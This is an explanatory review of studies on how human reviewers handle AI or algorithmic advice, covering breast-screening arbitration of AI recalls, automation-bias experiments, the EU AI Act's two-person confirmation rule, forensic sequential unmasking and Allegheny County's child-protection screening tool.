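A second reviewer can correct a mistake or overturn a right answer. In breast screening, reviewers dismiss most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of the cancers that it flags before people would normally find them.

### When an AI replaces the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues tested a workflow in which an AI replaces the second reader but people still arbitrate. They used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres in London. They left out 4,398 women, mostly because the AI could not process their scans, and analysed the other 45,602. They also knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round.

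The ordinary workflow used the decisions of the two people who had originally read each scan. In the other workflow, an AI made by Google replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers settled the 8,732 cases that the two workflows sent to arbitration. Each pair looked at the current scan and any earlier ones, then saw the notes of the human reader or readers. In the AI workflow, they also saw the AI's boxes around suspicious areas, but not its scores.

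The table shows the share of women whom each workflow classified correctly. The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader, human or AI, recommended recall. Next-round cancers are those found at the following screening.

| | With AI, before arbitration | With AI, after | Two people, before | Two people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the original screening found (352) | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
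| Interval cancers (136) | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

Arbitration prevented the recall of about 3,900 healthy women in the AI workflow. It also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the AI workflow would have recalled about 124 women with interval or next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the ordinary workflow. After arbitration, the workflows recalled 31 and 21 of these women, respectively.

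The two workflows had similar final accuracy, and the AI workflow met the study's standard for not being substantially worse. In the ordinary workflow, the pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the original arbitrators had caught using the same two readers' opinions (first row of the table). Some of the losses in the AI workflow may therefore reflect normal variation between panels, or the fact that no patient's care depended on the answers.

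Replacing a reader halved the number of first-stage readings but led to more arbitrations. One centre arbitrates only when two readers disagree, and its arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other arbitrates whenever either reader wants a recall, so it already arbitrated many more cases, and its total rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, and estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying that assumption to their counts gives a saving of about a third at both centres. The saving would be smaller in practice, because two people would still have to read the 8.7% of scans the AI cannot handle.

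### The recalls that panels overruled

The pairs overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers. The pairs also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or about 25 correct dismissals for each wrong one.

The next table compares these dismissals with the number of times the AI recommended recall. The first two totals are estimates based on the share of women whose scans the AI marked.

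| Woman's outcome | AI recalls | Recalls the pairs overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the original screening found | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The pairs rarely dismissed cancers that the original readers had also seen. But they upheld only 24% of the AI's recalls for cancers diagnosed later, about the same as the 26% they upheld for women without cancer. These rates give a d', which measures how well the pairs distinguished the AI's early detections from its false alarms, of about zero. The estimate is rough because the first reader's opinion also influenced the pairs. At one centre, women flagged for recall by both the first reader and the AI did not go to arbitration.

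Some of the 93 dismissals were also more reasonable than they look. For 84 of the women, experts had marked where the cancer was:

- In 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked only the wrong place.

The AI had therefore marked a cancer in 48 of the 84 women (57%). In the 36 women with only wrong marks, the pair may have been right that the marked area was harmless. A recall would have helped these women only if further tests had happened to find the cancer elsewhere.

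If the pairs had upheld every AI recall, they would have caused about 25 extra false alarms for each extra woman with cancer they recalled. Of the 2,400 women whose AI recall they overruled, 93 (3.9%) had cancer, compared with 20% of the women whom the AI workflow finally recalled. To do better, the pairs would have needed a way to tell those 93 women from the other 2,307.

### Does it matter who raised the concern?

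Warren and colleagues could not hide the AI's role from the pairs, so their study cannot show whether the same marks would have been more persuasive coming from a person. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, provides a closer comparison. Two radiologists and an AI read every scan independently, and every scan flagged by at least one of them then went to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report what happened to scans with each combination of flags.

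| Who flagged the scan | Scans discussed | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2 |

A scan that only one radiologist had flagged was three times as likely to lead to a recall as one that only the AI had flagged, but recalls from AI-only flags were over six times as likely to find cancer. When two of the three readers flagged a scan, flags from two radiologists led to a recall more often than flags from one radiologist and the AI, but those recalls found 9 cancers, compared with 61 for a radiologist and the AI. Recalls found invasive cancer 13% of the time after AI-only flags and 3.07% of the time after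 flags from a single radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, which may have hidden some of the AI's benefit. Grimm (2025) went further in the title of an accompanying editorial, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

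The figures do not prove that reviewers mistrust AI, because they leave out the cancers among women whom the discussion cleared. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, of which 20 show an obvious tumour and 980 show nothing a person would worry about. A panel with no prejudice against AI would recall few of these women and find cancer in nearly all of those it recalled. If a radiologist flagged another 1,000 scans, most of which looked slightly odd, the same panel would recall many more women and find fewer cancers per recall.

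In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledge that signs flagged by the AI may be less obvious to radiologists. They plan to count interval cancers among the women whom the discussion cleared. A high rate after AI-only flags would show that panels had dismissed real cancers, but not whether they did so because the flag came from an AI.

### Hiding the first reader's identity

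An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what reviewers know about the source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers. Four other radiologists each reviewed all the mammograms and could accept, remove or add marks.

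A computer randomly determined whether the first reading of each case came from a person or the AI, and whether the second reader learned which. The first readers' marks all appeared as identical boxes, so their style did not reveal the source. The researchers counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 second readings.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader changed it | Effect of the change |
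|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) | Correction |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) | Correction |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) | New error |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 55 (6%) | New error |

Second readers made 213 corrections and introduced 68 errors across AI and human first readings combined. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's.

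Another possibility is that the AI's errors were easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcium deposits and 46% over tiny ones, but only 21% over benign masses. These corrections did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did.

Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human seemed to help them correct errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of all cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not, counting cases with no error to correct. These figures combine AI and human first readers, so they support disclosing the source in general but cannot show that disclosure made radiologists more critical of AI in particular. The abstract nevertheless describes the increase as an effect of learning that the first reader was an AI.

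The 13 dismissed cancers are more informative about mistrust. The AI had marked all of them, and second readers dismissed none of the cancers that a human first reader had marked. But in six of the 13 cases, the second readers did not know that the mark came from an AI. This near-even split suggests that the marks themselves were often unconvincing, and most were on small masses or subtle asymmetries. Thirteen cases are too few, however, to rule out some prejudice against AI.

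Unlike in ordinary screening, more than a third of the women had cancer and there were no earlier mammograms for comparison. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the AI. Random assignment makes the comparisons between conditions more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Why reviewers catch false alarms and dismiss real finds

A reviewer usually checks an AI's mark by looking at the marked area. This works well when the area contains a familiar harmless feature, such as calcium in a blood vessel, but badly when the AI has responded to a pattern people cannot see, because a very early cancer and a false alarm may then look the same.

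Many interval cancers seem to be of this sort. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) examined the earlier screening scans of 119 women who later had interval cancers. Even in retrospect, radiologists found no abnormality on the scans of 82 of the women (69%).

A Norwegian review of 270 breast cancers, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, comes closer to explaining the dismissals. The AI had given its highest risk score to the screening scans of 120 interval cancers, and it had marked the correct place on 93 of those scans. Four radiologists who knew where the cancer had appeared thought that only 25 of the 93 showed signs that a reader might have noticed at the time. On the other 68, a reviewer would probably have dismissed the mark even after looking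 carefully at it.

For such scans, another radiologist adds little independent information because they look for the same visible signs as the first. The useful evidence may be that the AI has often been right about similar scans, which a box without a score does not show. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's confidence in each mark, or sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident. Direct recall would prevent reviewers from wrongly dismissing the AI's marks, but it would also remove the check that catches false alarms.

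False marks elsewhere on the scan may also have made the AI less believable. The 93 women with cancer whom the pairs wrongly cleared had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A reader who sees that one mark surrounds harmless tissue may take the next one less seriously. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the wrongly cleared cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI workflow.

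Earlier mammograms may have had a similar effect. They were available for 75% of the 93 women but only about half of the cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. The readers knew that the AI did not use earlier scans, so they may have dismissed a mark because the area looked unchanged. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable when earlier scans existed, and 12 said it marked too many calcium deposits. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

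Reviewers also learn from experience to expect false alarms. About 93% of the arbitrated cases involved women without cancer, so a reader who began dismissing flags more quickly would nearly always have been right. Even without AI, panels dismiss some correct concerns raised by human readers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women cleared by a consensus meeting were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both radiologists had cleared from the start.

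### Two people can make the same mistake

Reviewers who demand too much evidence can dismiss correct AI advice. Reviewers can also demand too little, because they believe the AI or expect a colleague to check it.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person protects against following automation blindly. Forty-eight students flew a simulated aircraft alone, and 48 pairs flew it together. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

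Skitka's *Automation*, a NASA report, describes an experiment that compared two-person crews with people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than people working alone on either measure, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The second person was also a weak check. One crew member made all the responses, while the other helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems, and neither had to give an independent answer.

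The same experiment tested ways of making people check instructions. Displaying the word "verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and telling people that they must verify instructions did not significantly reduce errors. Participants whose training explained how people over-rely on automation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

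Discussion can increase reliance on AI. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Ninety-three people decided alone, and 92 groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a program that several American states have used for this purpose.

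Groups followed the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. In the chat logs, some people used the program's prediction as a starting point and some groups used it to break ties, which may explain why groups followed it more. A prediction that everyone has already seen can therefore affect a decision twice, first by influencing each person's opinion and then by breaking a tie. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on the program less, but were not more accurate. The program was right on only about 57% of the cases in the experiment, so following it more or less often could not have changed accuracy much.

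Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) looked for it in a task based on mammography. Participants searched noisy grey images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. The images stayed blurred except where the participant pointed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image people inspected and for how long.

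In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Neither inspector searched less than people working alone. With their answers combined, two inspectors found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that were scripted, and correct for the first three-quarters of the task. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was significant, and it may partly reflect extra effort by first inspectors, who knew that someone would check their work. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.4 over the whole task, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors.

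In the last quarter of the task, the scripted partner marked nothing, although the images contained nine targets. Second inspectors found an average of 3.1 targets, about the same as people working alone, who found 3.2. Seeing a reliable partner's marks therefore did not clearly make second inspectors worse at noticing what the partner missed.

Other experiments have found a larger effect. Cymek describes earlier research in which second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results and had other tasks at the same time. In another study, people proofreading a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. None of these experiments involved AI, but a radiologist who reviews scans between other duties may also be tempted to check less carefully.

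### What a clinic can change

A clinic can decide what the second reviewer sees, who the reviewer is, and what the reviewer must do before overruling the AI. Researchers have tested only some of these choices.

| Choice | Tested with reviewers or crews? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or show the first person's marks | Yes, in separate laboratory experiments without AI | Pairs beat individuals either way; second inspectors who saw marks searched faster than first inspectors |
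| Say whether a person or an AI read first | Yes, with four radiologists | More corrections when they knew |
| Hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has answered | Only by recombining existing answers | More accurate than AI advice to one person |
| Use a senior reviewer instead of a peer | No direct trial | Unknown |
| Remind people to verify | Yes, with students | No significant benefit |
| Train people about over-reliance | Yes, with students | Fewer wrong instructions followed, but no fewer missed events |
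| Require a reason for overruling the AI | No | Unknown |
| Show the AI's confidence in each mark | No | Unknown |
| Tell reviewers about later outcomes | No | Unknown |

Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer keeps the second opinion independent but makes it harder to check a specific concern. Cymek cites a mammography study in which blind second reading found slightly more cancers and caused slightly more false alarms. When a scan is sent for second review because the AI flagged a faint sign, a blind reviewer may also miss it. A clinic could ask for a blind answer and then show the reviewer the AI's mark, although this would take longer.

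Naming the source helped the radiologists in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, but it made no clear difference in the film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues. Participants in the film-review experiments received the second opinion as advice instead of reviewing someone else's work.

Senior reviewers did better than weaker ones in the analysis of the confirmation tree, which sends disagreements between a person and an AI to another person. That analysis did not include faint cancers that even experts struggle to see. The pairs in the London study averaged 13.5 years' experience but still dismissed most of the AI's early finds. Sossavi and colleagues had too few second readers to test whether experience changed how they treated the AI.

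A clinic could also require reviewers to give a reason before overruling the AI, such as "unchanged since the last scan" or "calcium in a blood vessel". This might prevent hasty dismissals and would leave a record to check later. It could also push reviewers to accept false alarms they cannot explain, so a trial would need to count unnecessary recalls as well as cancers. A box to tick would probably achieve little, since the "verify" reminders failed.

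Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback on later outcomes might teach reviewers which kinds of marks to take seriously. Many outcomes take years to emerge, so a programme might use old scans with known outcomes instead. Such practice may not be enough, since the readers in the London study had worked through 100 old cases beforehand that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and where it was.

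## Rules that require a second person: biometric identification, forensic science and child protection

Outside medicine, some organisations already have written rules about when a second person must examine a decision. The European Union's AI Act will require two people to confirm certain computer-generated identifications. Forensic scientists have proposed a second examination when an examiner revises a confident judgement after seeing a suspect's sample. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from a risk-scoring tool's default. Only the forensic proposal resembles a change trigger, which calls for a review when a person switches to the AI's answer.

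### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The EU rule covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from their faces or other physical traits without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares a face from a security camera with pictures indexed from the internet. The rule does not cover a camera that people must step in front of at a stadium entrance, or software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be.

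Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, an organisation may not act on a match from a biometric identification system unless the match has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that the requirement is disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas might lead to an arrest or a deportation.

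The duty depends on the type of system and applies when the organisation wants to act on a match, whether or not anyone has changed their mind. In a face search, the operator usually has no initial judgement to change, because the software proposes the person. The Act does not require the two people who verify the match to record an answer before seeing it, but the system's logs must identify them. The operator may be one of the two.

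Suppose a system proposes 100 matches, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a trained person confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. With one person checking, the organisation acts on 72 right matches and 4 wrong ones. If a second person with the same skill checks independently and both must agree, it acts on about 65 right matches and 1 wrong one. If the second person approves whatever the first approved, the figures stay at 72 and 4.

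The benefit therefore depends on how separate the two checks are, because people who see the same computer output may make the same mistake. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches, all innocent people. The researchers assigned similarity scores to the matches at random but presented them as the software's. Participants judged a face to be more similar to the perpetrator's when it had a higher score, and 74% of them identified one of the innocent people as the perpetrator in that task.

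If those participants had spread their choices evenly over the three faces, two of them working independently would have picked the same innocent person about 18% of the time. If they had all picked the face with the highest score, this would have happened 55% of the time. An organisation could reduce this risk by hiding the scores from both people until they have answered, but Article 14(5) does not require organisations to do so.

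There is no evidence yet on how the rule works in practice, because it does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with other duties for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed the regulation in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

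### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample

In 2004, a computer search of a fingerprint database returned Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as a possible match for a fingerprint linked to the Madrid train bombings. FBI examiners said they were certain the print was his, but it was not. They had studied his prints alongside the Madrid print without first analysing each one alone (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022, *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*). The colleagues who verified the match also knew the first examiner's conclusion.

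The first examiner had originally marked seven points on the Madrid print, but reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. Forensic scientists call this circular reasoning, because the suspect's sample shapes how the examiner reads the evidence it is supposed to be tested against. Sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this by having the examiner analyse and document the crime scene sample before seeing the reference sample from a known person. The original version still let examiners make unlimited changes to their analysis after seeing the reference sample, provided they documented the changes.

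In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued that documenting changes makes biased ones visible but does not stop them. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits which changes examiners can make. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also make examiners state their confidence in each part of the initial analysis. Examiners could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but the laboratory could forbid changes to confident ones or send them to another examiner for blind review.

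They also suggested that when an examiner is unsure about many features of the evidence, several examiners should analyse it independently and then reach a consensus before anyone sees the reference sample.

The blind review of revised judgements is the closest precedent for a change trigger. An examiner records a judgement and a confidence level, then sees new information, and a second person reviews the change if the examiner abandons a judgement they had been sure of. But the examiner is revising a description of the evidence, such as where a ridge ends, and has given no initial answer on whether the prints match. Dror and colleagues proposed the review as one of several possible safeguards and did not test it.

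An expanded version of the procedure is closer to AI decision support. It ranks information by how strongly it could bias the examiner, how open it is to interpretation and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues apply it to fingerprint databases, whose search software ranks possible matches by similarity. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates. A second analyst compares them with the crime-scene print, records a decision and only then sees the rankings. If the rankings change that decision, the second analyst must document and justify the change. This reveals switches to the computer's answer, but a switch does not automatically trigger a second review.

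### How often examiners revise their analysis

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) measured how often examiners revise their marks. Each of 170 practising examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The software made them mark the crime-scene print before it showed the reference print, and recorded every later change. The marks were mostly minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The table shows how often examiners added or deleted any minutiae.

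| Examiner's conclusion | Comparisons | Minutiae added or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger, correct | 1,695 | 90.3% |
| Same finger, wrong | 1 | 100% |
| Different fingers, correct | 427 | 28.1% |
| Different fingers, wrong | 130 | 40.8% |

A rule that sent every changed identification to a second examiner would have required about 1,530 reviews to catch one error. If the second answer replaced the first, the second examiner would have had to be right more than 99.9% of the time to improve accuracy.

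Limiting reviews to changes in confident judgements would not have helped much. Examiners coloured each area of the print by clarity, and "clear" meant they were certain which minutiae were present and which were not. They still changed minutiae in clear areas in 72% of the comparisons that ended in an identification, or about 1,220 cases. Dror and colleagues had in mind ratings of individual judgements, which might be more selective than these ratings of areas. Many examiners worked for agencies that require little or no marking, so some of the changes may reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

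Added or deleted minutiae were a weak warning sign of wrong exclusions, in which an examiner decided that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. Reviewing every exclusion with such a change would have covered about 53 of the 130 wrong exclusions and 120 of the 427 correct ones.

In the only wrong identification, the examiner deleted 16 minutiae, added 13, moved one and left none in its original place, yet rated the comparison as easy. A threshold for very large changes would have caught this error. But Ulery and colleagues warn that large changes are neither a sensitive nor a specific sign of error, because an earlier study had found false identifications without them and examiners sometimes made them on correct identifications.

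A blind second examination would probably have caught the error too. Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair of prints, eight excluded a match and two were undecided. In the Mayfield case, by contrast, the verifiers knew the first examiner's conclusion and agreed with it.

The examiner's general habits may have been a better warning than the changes in that one case. This examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons and deleted an average of 7.5 per comparison, while the median examiner deleted 0.7. Ulery and colleagues suggest looking for examiners with unusually high rates of change and using software to flag comparisons with extensive changes for further verification. A clinic could monitor switch rates in the same way, although a user may switch often because they have a better AI.

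Strict limits on revision could also block correct decisions. Examiners first rated whether each crime-scene print was good enough to support an identification. They later made 103 identifications from prints they had initially rated as useful only for ruling people out, and all 103 were correct. A rule against revising that rating would have blocked those identifications without preventing any errors in this test.

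Having to record features in detail may have changed examiners' decisions. They identified 26% of such prints when the reference came from the same finger, compared with 1.8% in an earlier test that did not require them to mark features. The gap remained when the researchers compared only pairs used in both tests. The researchers suspect that marking corresponding features led examiners to see more potential for an identification.

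### Why some experts object

Some practising examiners prefer a more flexible process. Ulery and colleagues cite an argument for letting the stages of an examination recur and blend, and note that examiners have to look back from the reference print to the crime-scene print to check for discrepancies. A strict sequence could discourage an examiner from correcting an oversight.

In a 2014 paper, fingerprint examiner Glenn Langenburg and two colleagues played down the effect of examiners' expectations and questioned the need for this solution. A published reply, *Do Observer Effects Matter?*, criticises how they scored and classified cases, and disputes their conclusions about the size of the problem and the value of sequential unmasking.

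Information that could bias an examiner may also be essential. To avoid bias, the pathologist in the George Floyd case declined to watch the video of his arrest before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are the starting point for an investigation and that nobody should withhold them at any stage. Similarly, a radiologist may need a patient's history to interpret a scan. A rule that requires recording an initial judgement can delay the AI's advice without delaying access to that history.

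Laboratories also usually need management approval and considerable resources to introduce such procedures, as Kunkler and Roy (2023) point out in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*. An examiner can analyse the evidence before the reference sample without waiting for a new policy, but cannot easily arrange a blind review alone. Some laboratories have changed their procedures. The FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear procedure partly because of the Mayfield error, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

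### Supervisors and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and recommend whether to "screen in" a report, or send it for investigation. Since August 2016 they have used a predictive tool that combines hundreds of pieces of information from county records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare.

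The software defaults to "screen in" for the highest-risk reports. It defaults to "screen out" when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Intake supervisors can override either default, and the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) confirms that they regularly do.

A screener who wants to leave a high-scoring report uninvestigated therefore needs a supervisor to overrule the tool. This is the reverse of a change trigger, because the extra approval is required when a screener rejects the tool's advice. A screener who planned to close a report but changed their mind because of a high score can follow the default without special approval. The rule makes rejecting the tool's advice harder than accepting it, but it does not add a new reviewer, since supervisors also see screeners' other recommendations.

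Screeners record information from the call and can see the score when they make their recommendation. They do not have to record a judgement before seeing the score, so the county cannot tell how often it changed a screener's mind.

Despite the default, staff rejected 39% of the tool's automatic screen-in flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Only half of the screeners surveyed for the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Those who lacked confidence worried that it could not account for a family's individual circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

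A software fault caused the tool to display the wrong score for some reports, which provided some evidence on whether staff rejected the right scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Staff had the caller's account and could look up the underlying records, so they had ways to notice that a score did not fit.

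Staff followed right scores more often than wrong ones, so in the terms used for AI advice, their d' was above zero. But a "wrong" score here is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still mislead, and those errors may be harder to spot. The comparison does not separate the supervisors' contribution from the screeners', so it cannot show whether requiring approval improved decisions.

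Overrides may also have reduced unfairness. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises research which found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Staff could narrow the racial gap and still miss children in danger, so less bias does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

The high-risk default led to more investigations of general protective services reports, which mostly involve neglect and similar concerns. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that, for these reports, children under the high-risk protocol became substantially more likely to be screened in after the county introduced a newer version of the tool. Among the children screened in, the share the county then accepted for services fell by 8 percentage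 points. The extra investigations may have been less likely to find a family that needed help, but the county changed other policies at the same time, and the share also fell for reports of abuse.

Individual overrides are hard to judge because screened-out reports are not investigated. If the county hears nothing more about a family, the child may have been safe or the harm may have gone unnoticed.

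### Which mistakes each rule can catch

| | Article 14(5) | Linear sequential unmasking | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a second review | A match the organisation wants to act on | A change to a confident judgement, in one proposed version | A wish to reject the default |
| Recorded before the new information | No judgement required | Features of the evidence and confidence in them | No judgement required |
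| Second reviewer | Another trained person with authority | Another examiner, unaware of the first one's work | A supervisor who can see the score |
| Main error it can catch | Accepting a false match | Reading a suspect's features into the evidence | Rejecting a correct warning |
| Errors it misses | Matches the system or the first person missed | Errors that involve no revision | Accepting a wrong score |

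The EU's rule makes a false match harder to accept, but some true matches are lost as well. Allegheny's high-risk default makes a warning harder to reject, which leads to some unnecessary investigations of families. Each rule guards against the mistake its makers feared most. Both shift c (readiness to accept advice) without necessarily raising d' (the ability to judge it). Only the forensic design proposes keeping the first person's work from the reviewer.
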